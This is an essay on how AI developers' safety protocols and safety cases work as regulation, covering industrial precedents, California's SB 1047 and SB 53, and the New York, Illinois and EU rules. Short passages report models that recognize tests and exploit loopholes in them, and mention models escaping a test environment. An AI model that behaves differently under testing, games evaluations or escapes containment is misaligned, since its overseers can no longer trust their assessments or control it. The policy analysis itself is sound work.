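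The answer also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how researchers divide safety from ethics, uses the dominant definition in developers' safety frameworks, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons, and catastrophe. Under this definition, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless the bias is mainly a frontier-safety problem. Raji and Dobbe's example of predictive policing would probably not count as safety either.

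### The 2026 edition of the international report

People from both camps contributed to the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Dobbe, Hendrycks and Maas were informal reviewers, as was Abigail Jacobs, one of Kroll's coauthors. Shalaleh Rismani, who led the trials of STPA on AI systems, was one of the core writers. These roles show that the experts on system safety had access to the text, but they don't show what the experts changed in it.

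The new edition moved away from Dobbe's position by narrowing its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. But the new edition looks broader in one respect than the report Dobbe criticized, because its chapter on risk management has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient, as well as on technical safeguards. None of the headings uses the term "system safety", and the experts make no policy recommendations.

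Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these efforts were still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. They also found that testing before release had become less dependable. Models more often recognized when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Dobbe had complained that a test describes the model and not the system around it. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the result may not accurately describe even the model. A company that relies on such tests to decide whether a release is safe can therefore follow its framework exactly and still misjudge the release's safety.

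## The developer safety protocol as a form of regulation

On its own, a developer's safety protocol is a statement of intent. It becomes a form of regulation when someone outside the company can hold the developer to it. How well this works depends on what the developer promised and what the outsider can check.

### How a protocol works

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete protocol would contain. The steps below simplify that description and use invented examples about biological weapons.

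1. *Identify the risks.* The developer lists known dangers, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. A model might help a novice make a pathogen, for instance.
2. *Set a tolerance.* The developer states how much risk it will accept, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. *Set thresholds in pairs.* A danger threshold might be a score on a test of laboratory skills. The matching protection threshold might be the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards must block. If a model crosses the danger threshold, its safeguards have to meet the protection threshold.
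4. *Choose safeguards in advance.* These include security against theft of the model and filters against misuse.
5. *Promise to stop.* If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or release.
6. *Assign responsibility.* The protocol names who makes these decisions and who checks them.

Once a developer has trained a model, it has spent the money and may have announced a launch date, so it has a motive to find the remaining risk acceptable. If it published its risk tolerance before training, others can see if it later loosens that limit.

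An outsider may check only that a plan exists, judge the plan itself, or watch whether the company follows it, but each check can miss something. The two food examples in the table come from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003).

| The outsider checks | Example | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a plan exists | A journalist looks for a developer's protocol on its website | The plan promises almost nothing |
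| The plan | Canadian regulators approve a fish processor's safety plan before the company uses it | The company doesn't follow the plan |
| The company's conduct | American inspectors watch whether a meat plant follows its plan | The company faithfully follows a bad plan |

### Regulating how companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer divide what a firm does into planning, acting and producing results. Management-based regulation applies to the planning, rules that prescribe a technology apply to the acting, and performance standards apply to the results. They think management-based regulation works best when a regulator can't easily measure the results, and when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescription to suit them all.

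Catastrophic risk from AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, since a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of how close one came to happening. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is also too varied for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by zip code. They prefer regulation that works like a leash, which gives a dog room to explore while a person keeps hold of it.

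The argument from variety is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier developers, a small number of companies that train broadly similar models. For these companies, the overall argument depends mostly on how fast the technology changes. In the leash comparison, the company holds the leash, so someone else has to check that it is still controlling its models.

Whether a company plans seriously depends on its incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer describe with a small model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's gain from carrying out its plan, which is negative if doing so costs more than it saves. *P*₁ is the expected penalty for having no plan, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for having one but not carrying it out. A company with a plan will carry it out if *M* > −*P*₂. A company without one will make one if E(*M*) − *C* > −*P*₁, where E(*M*) is the gain it expects before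 planning.

Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected gain becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, and the company would rather not plan. A law that only punishes companies for breaking their own plans can therefore discourage planning. If the law also requires a plan, a company can still write one that commits it to little.

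The same inequality shows how large a penalty has to be. If delaying a release would cost a developer $10 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is not enough by itself to make the delay worthwhile. The developer may still keep its promise because it cares about its reputation or about the danger.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and, if a firm does not cooperate, move up a pyramid of sanctions, from warnings through fines to the loss of a license. Persuasion works better when the firm knows that sanctions could follow. The book also discusses *enforced self-regulation*, in which a firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes illegal.

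*Regulatory Markets* (2023) places almost all Western regulation of AI so far in the management-based category, and treats enforced self-regulation as another name for management-based regulation. But in Ayres and Braithwaite's version of enforced self-regulation, a regulator can reject the firm's rules, and their pyramid of sanctions ends in one that can close the firm. A law that requires a developer to publish a protocol and follow it may provide for neither.

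### Evidence from factories and meat plants

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made manufacturers review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared plants under such laws with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 plants. The regulated plants made larger cuts in the total weight of chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. In an earlier version of the analysis, the difference in reductions was nearly 60,000 pounds.

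Massachusetts credits its planning law with part of a 41 percent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states that had no comparable law. Bennear's design allows for trends that affected all plants, but the states chose whether to pass these laws and may have differed in other ways. Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these programs, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

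This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when the law sets no target. Massachusetts did not require plants to carry out their plans, yet about 80 percent of those surveyed had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The evidence is weaker for AI, because factories save money by wasting fewer chemicals. Some AI safeguards also pay for themselves, such as protecting a valuable model from theft, but postponing a profitable release usually does not.

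Scholars recommend management-based regulation where nobody can measure the results, but Bennear could test it because plants reported their releases in pounds. Nobody has a similar measure of catastrophic AI risk, and there are about a dozen companies to study, compared with Bennear's 31,000 plants.

Flawed safety plans can go uncorrected when inspectors are present but can't judge them, as in US meat processing. Since the late 1990s, US Department of Agriculture rules have required each plant to have a plan that identifies the points where contamination could occur, sets limits there and monitors them. In 2000 and 2001 the department closely reviewed 47 plants, slightly less than 1 percent of those it inspects, and found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Its inspectors were in the plants all the time but lacked the training to evaluate a plan's design. Officials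 in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans.

Even so, *Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this comparison doesn't control for other causes, but it suggests that flawed plans can be better than none. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer plans and could review every one before a release, but it would have difficulty finding people who understood them.

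In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) reviewed research on pollution and found that management-based strategies led to real improvements. But they thought these improvements were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for the strategies to become the mainstay of environmental policy.

### The safety case

The most demanding kind of protocol is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In an ordinary protocol, a company explains how it will manage danger. If a regulator requires a safety case, the company must show that it has already managed the danger, and missing evidence counts against the company.

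The idea is closely associated with Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal disc that was not leak-tight. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited shortly before and had missed the weaknesses in how the platform managed such work.

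Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator submit a safety case for its installation, and that the Health and Safety Executive take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Under regulations that followed in 1992, an operator could run a platform only if the executive accepted its safety case. Cullen's remedy therefore combined a duty on each company with a stronger regulator for the whole sector. British rules on major industrial hazards had already required safety cases since 1984, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

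Researchers have applied the idea to AI in papers such as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument a developer could make.

- *Inability:* the model can't do the dangerous thing. This is the simplest argument, but it weakens as models improve, and it depends on tests that models increasingly recognize.
- *Control:* the model could do it, but the safeguards would prevent harm. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment is the kind of event that a control argument has to rule out.
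- *Alignment:* the model is unlikely to try. To show this, a developer would need to know how the model will behave when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

An oil company can support its safety case with decades of experience of pipes and fires, but an AI developer has much less to draw on. An honest developer might find that it can't complete the argument. That would be useful to a regulator, provided the developer then had to stop.

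### How a safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after midair refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry's report, treats that document's poor quality as one cause of the loss.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, describes what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although about 40 percent of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the plane. It took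 nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for support for a conclusion they had already reached. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be shorter, and wanted pilots and maintenance crews to help write them.

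He still calls safety cases invaluable. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can look finished and still fail completely. It doesn't show how often this happens, because aircraft that good safety cases protect from accidents don't prompt inquiries.

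The lesson about authorship applies only partly to AI. Developers write their own protocols, so the people who know the models can contribute, whereas the Nimrod's crews could not contribute to its safety case. But developers also want to release their models, and the Nimrod safety case went wrong partly because nobody involved had a reason to doubt its conclusion.

### Symbolic compliance and the knowledge of firms

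The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without specifying exactly what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Over time, judges came to accept these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Scholars call this *symbolic compliance*. In Edelman's account, it lets companies evade an ambiguous law and also shapes how courts later interpret that law.

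Michael Power, who studies accounting, made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine a company's system of controls, which leaves a paper trail, instead of the activity it is supposed to control. Kroll and colleagues cite Power when they warn that risk management can become an end in itself. They count much of the auditing and documentation of AI models among the rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. A former railway inspector made the same complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which Cullen also led, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

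AI safety protocols could drift in this way. Developers wrote them before any legislature required them, and Stelling and colleagues note that new laws use them as a source and a point of reference. But showing that Edelman's process is under way would require finding regulators or courts that accept a protocol as proof of safety without asking whether it works.

The main reply is that companies know things a regulator doesn't. A plant's managers understand their machinery and staff well enough to foresee problems that an inspector would miss, and an AI developer knows far more about its own models than any agency. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's law partly on these grounds, because it lets the companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. (Expertise can move, too. One of the report's writers has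 since joined the California agency that receives incident reports, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.)

Companies can see some hazards that outsiders can't, which is a good reason to let them write the safety plan but a poor one for letting them judge it. Coglianese and Lazer observe that these hazards are also the ones a company can most easily leave out. A company gains little by listing an expensive problem that no inspector would find. Early review by a regulator, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurements all make such omissions harder, and all three require someone outside the company.

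### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they could be. Each level had its own security and release requirements, and the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It modeled the levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, a documented borrowing from another field's safety practice but not from Perrow, the Berkeley group or Leveson.

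OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety protocols by May 2024. That month, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a protocol before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Outsiders could see whether a company had published a protocol but had no right to inspect what it did afterwards.

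### How the protocols score

Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 published company protocols to risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each protocol on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion, was 54 percent, three times the median.

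| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy long-established arrangements from other industries. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 protocols scored zero on internal audit. Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, but this is harder to attribute to reluctance because some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

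Most of the protocols scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, a gap Perrow would have expected. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and several measured their risks against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The incentive model predicts this of a company that must publish a plan but would rather not be bound by it, although real uncertainty about the technology would produce some of the same vagueness.

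The percentages involve judgment, and one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the benchmark they used. The scores reflect whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A developer may also do more than it promises, especially if its lawyers advise against promising much, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't measure how well it manages risk.

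The criticism of vague commitments is stronger, because anyone can check the wording. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the protocols are currently more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments or made them less specific. Unless a company publishes a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned something or lowered its standards.

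## How California's SB 1047 lost its proposed regulator

In 2024, California lawmakers proposed a state office to oversee AI developers' safety protocols, gave it more power, and then removed it from the bill, SB 1047. This is the best-documented case of an AI bill losing its proposed regulator, because the record includes the successive drafts, two committee analyses and a sponsor's explanation of the last changes.

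### Licensing proposals in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended at a US Senate hearing "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. That year, an office of the Commerce Department asked the public how to govern AI and received more than 1,400 responses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* reports that several responses, including the Center's own, supported licensing because it could reduce the pressure on competing companies to cut corners.

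Under the system the newsletter describes, a company might have to tighten its information security before training a frontier model. It might also have to plan for gradual deployment and incident response, and review dangerous research internally before publishing it. After training, it might have to show that the model was safe, as a drug maker does for the Food and Drug Administration. Most of these measures also appear in the 2023 overview that Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote with Mazeika and Woodside, but there they are mainly advice to companies, whereas a license would have let an agency enforce them.

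Anthropic suggested that if the government didn't want to license models itself, it could rely on private auditors, much as financial regulators rely on credit rating agencies.

### The Frontier Model Division

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The outside groups backing the bill, called sponsors in California, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Wiener said this was more than anyone had yet used.

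The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. It gave the Division twelve duties, including these:

- review the certifications that developers sent in each year, and publish a summary of the findings
- write safety standards, and accredit outside bodies to certify that developers met them
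- publish anonymized reports of safety incidents
- run confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law
- advise the attorney general on possible violations
- charge fees to cover its costs

The incident reports and forums would have served the whole industry. Many developers would also have had to implement the Division's guidance, which would have given its standards force. But the Division could not have licensed a model, inspected a company or ordered a halt. If a developer seemed to be breaking the law, the attorney general would have had to sue. The Center had supported licensing the year before, so the proposed regulator was already weaker by the time the bill was introduced.

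One clause came close to Perrow's question of whether anyone should build a technology at all. It would have barred a developer from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from certain other causes, or comparably severe harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself. By July the clause was gone, and the ban applied only to using or releasing a dangerous model.

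### Lawmakers first made it stronger

Early reviews of the bill supported the Division. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), prepared for an April hearing, suggested that Wiener strengthen the Division's role and increase its resources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted the Division either to audit developers itself or to certify independent auditors. The institute wrote in its letter that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". Tech Policy Press reported that the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

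In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the Division two more powers, described in the committee's analysis (2024). The Division would accredit auditors, and from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from one of them before using or releasing a covered model. From 2027 the Division could also change the computing thresholds, in case smaller models became dangerous or larger ones proved harmless.

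Committee staff noticed that the Division would now decide both who had to comply and how strictly, so they moved it to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the two houses of the legislature would fill the other two seats.

The certificate was the closest SB 1047 came to licensing. No developer could have released a covered model without the approval of an auditor accredited by a state office. The committee denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", and the state would not have approved models itself.

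This requirement lasted about two weeks. The California Legislature's text of 3 July replaced the certificate with an annual audit and required the Division only to publish advice on how to conduct one. By then developers only had to "consider" the Division's safety guidance, and its duties no longer included the confidential forums. The Division had lost much of its authority over developers six weeks before Wiener agreed to remove it from the bill.

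### The August amendments

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center's action fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the next amendments removed the Division in response to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over what he called the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The board remained and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of infrastructure, and AI safety.

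The final column below describes the version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that both houses of the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

| | February | July | Passed in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body in charge | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, whose rules need approval from a nine-member board |
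| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2028, with state advice for auditors | Every year from 2026, with binding state rules for auditors |
| Who receives incident reports | The Division, which publishes anonymized versions | The Division, which publishes anonymized versions | The attorney general, with no duty to publish them |
| When the largest penalties apply | Any violation | Any violation from 2026 | Violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
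| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

"Overhead" is a doubtful description of what the state would have saved, since it would still have written regulations every year and needed four more board members. The bill no longer created an office whose job included reading the documents developers sent in. Developers would instead send their annual statements and incident reports to the attorney general, but the bill did not require anyone to review them or look for patterns across companies. It also dropped the fees that would have paid for such work.

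Other changes in August made outside scrutiny easier. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of sending them only to the Division. Audits would begin two years earlier, and auditors could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting what they found. (The state's rules for auditors were not due until a year after the first audits.)

The largest penalties were 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek these sums only if a violation killed or injured someone, led to property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Smaller penalties remained for retaliating against whistleblowers,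 and for auditors and operators of large computing clusters who broke the rules that applied to them. A court could still issue an injunction, although Calvin notes that California law reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model of incentives, the change lowered the expected penalty for ignoring a protocol. A developer that skipped its own tests would owe none of the percentage-based penalties if nothing dangerous followed. The attorney general would have to wait for harm or a clear threat of it, whereas system safety engineers try to catch a failing control before either appears.

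The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" altered the developer's duty. Under the earlier wording, a protocol had to give grounds for believing that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. That resembles a safety case, although the July text added that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so a company could take every precaution expected of it and still release a dangerous model without breaching that duty. Calvin defends the change because nobody can foresee every harm and courts already know the standard from negligence cases.

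A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of similar developers. In February this comparison had been one of the points the Division was to consider when drafting model jury instructions. The comparison rewards a company for doing better than its competitors, but it is a weak test if all of their protocols are poor. Stelling and colleagues' median score of 18 percent, from a year later, suggests that this was a real possibility.

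### The duties that stayed

Every version from February to August contained these duties for developers:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, starting before training
- be able to shut down the model and the copies under the developer's control
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, and review it every year
- test whether the model could cause a critical harm
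- keep the model off the market if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable
- have a senior executive sign an annual statement on compliance
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- let employees take concerns to the attorney general without retaliation

Some of these duties grew as the Division shrank. The February version of the bill let a developer avoid most of them by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. Later drafts had a similar "limited duty exemption". The Assembly's privacy committee removed it in June, arguing that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that assumed all models above a certain size were dangerous. After that, every developer of a covered model needed a protocol.

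The bill's incident rule was also broader than the one in SB 53, which California passed a year later. Under SB 1047, an event counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. This could have covered a near miss such as a model escaping from a test.

### The objections and the sponsors

Calvin does not say who complained about overhead. The opposition letters quoted in the Senate's April analysis are mainly about developers' duties, and none contains direct criticism of the Division. Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that the computing thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They also called the safety determination a catch-22, because a developer had to make it before training the model that was supposed to be tested. Committee staff replied that a developer only had to decide *whether*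 it could make the determination, and could train under safeguards if it couldn't. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, said the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines getting out of control.

Two objections did bear on the case for a state regulator. CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety, and the coalition wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute's standards. Rob Sherman, a vice president of Meta, complained in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). But missing standards and obsolete thresholds are also reasons to have a body that can write standards and update thresholds, so abolishing the Division resolved neither complaint. It only partly reduced the risk of a second set of rules, because another state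 agency took over the guidance.

These two committees were not asking for a smaller regulator either. The Senate committee wanted the Division to have more resources. The Assembly committee was worried enough about the Division's power to put a board over it, but gave the Division more to do.

The sponsors seem to have wanted the regulator and given it up as a concession. The Center had supported licensing, the Division was in the bill from the first day, and Calvin presents its removal as a response to other people's concerns. The sponsors kept the functions Calvin considered most important and gained binding rules for auditors.

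The sponsors don't seem to have treated the Division as central to the bill, however. In the Senate analysis, Encode Justice lists four key safeguards, all of them duties on developers. Economic Security California Action writes about fair pricing, and the passage from the Center is about why the risks are serious. Calvin's overview describes the bill as "light-touch" from its earliest stages. These public documents were all meant to win support, so they can't show how hard the sponsors fought for the Division in private. I would guess they wanted it but valued the duties more.

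It is also unclear whether the concession gained the bill any support. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, where only one member had voted against the bill in May. Opposition might have grown even more without the amendments.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly privacy committee reproduced much of his message the following year in *CalCompute* (2025), its analysis of SB 53. Newsom gave three main reasons:

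- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.
- It did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

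Newsom accepted the need for regulation. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected one of the industry's main arguments, that the state had no role. The committee's long extract contains no complaint about the board or overhead, so the August amendments may have addressed an objection that was not decisive for him.

The bill's text gave some support to his first reason. The state could adjust the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the rule that the law covered a newly trained model only if its computing power had also cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, a dangerous model could have fallen below that amount and outside the law, as the Assembly committee had pointed out in June.

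The second reason resembles Leveson's and Dobbe's arguments, but the extract cites neither of them. The idea had a more immediate source in the Chamber of Commerce, which had been arguing that liability should rest with the person who misuses a model, not with a developer who could not foresee the misuse. People can therefore ask about the setting in which a model is used either to add controls there or to move responsibility away from the developer.

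Regulating AI according to where it is used would also require more institutions to decide which uses are high-risk and supervise the hospitals, banks and utilities involved. This approach is poorly suited to the harms in SB 1047 that do not depend on where a model is used, such as help with biological weapons.

### Where the bill's ideas came from

None of the three system safety theories appears in the committees' explanations of SB 1047 or in Calvin's overview. The Senate and Assembly analyses draw on open letters about extinction, the Asilomar Principles (a 2017 list of goals for AI research) and federal documents. The closest they come to system safety theory is a passage they both quote from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and says that risks can emerge from the way technical and social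 factors interact. Neither analysis connects this passage to any provision of the bill, and a threshold based on computing power takes no account of social factors.

The documented source of the bill's duties is the AI industry. Wiener told the Senate committee that they were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". He later called the bill a way to codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Senate staff supported the comparison by citing seven companies' voluntary promises at the White House in 2023 on testing, security and sharing information about risks. No developer had a comparable model for a public regulator, so that part of the bill had to come from elsewhere.

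The theories would most plausibly have reached the bill through the Center for AI Safety, by way of Hendrycks's writing and the action fund's sponsorship. These links show that the theories could have influenced the bill, but a drafter could also have taken audits, incident reports and shutdown plans from many other industries without knowing any of the theories.

The committee's staff did quote Hendrycks's textbook twice in their 2025 analysis of SB 53. One passage is about AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs, and the other is about powerful people using AI to suppress dissent. Both come from the book's opening pages, well before the chapter on safety engineering.

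## What the laws in force ask of developers and of governments

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to work out another approach. They published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener sought to implement it through his next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat much of it word for word. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties.

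As of December 2026, only the laws of California and the EU were in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later.

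The table separates what developers must do from what public bodies must or may do. The state entries come from the California Legislature's final text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entries take developers' duties from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the Commission's powers from the AI Act.

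| Law | The developer | The public body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **California**, in force | Publishes a safety framework and follows it; publishes a report on each new model; sends the state summaries of risks from internal use; reports critical safety incidents; does not mislead the public or punish protected whistleblowers | *Must* review incident reports, send lawmakers a yearly summary and advise them on definitions. *May* forward reports to other public bodies and sue for up to $1 million per violation |
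| **New York**, from January 2027 | Same as California, without the whistleblower rules; also files a disclosure statement every two years and pays a share of the regulator's costs | *Must* review incident reports, publish a list of large developers and report yearly to lawmakers. *May* write rules, fine developers that don't file, and sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois**, from January 2027 | Same as California; also files a yearly disclosure statement and pays a fee; from 2028, hires an independent auditor every year | *Must* review incident reports, publish a list of large developers and report yearly to lawmakers. *May* ask for the audit report, fine developers that don't file, and sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
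| **EU**, in force | Under the code: sets limits on risk and goes ahead only within them; gives regulators its full framework and a report on each model; assigns responsibility for risk; promotes a healthy risk culture; reports serious incidents | *May* demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine the developer |

### California's plan without a minimum standard

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. New York's wording is a little stricter, since the framework must describe "in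 detail" how the company "handles" the same topics.

None of the three state laws contains SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a large developer promises in its framework to pause under certain conditions, the attorney general can sue it for breaking that promise. But wording such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues often found, commits the developer to very little. The developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

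The new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's older, more general law. The statute gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update whistleblowers every month and share the reports with directors every quarter.

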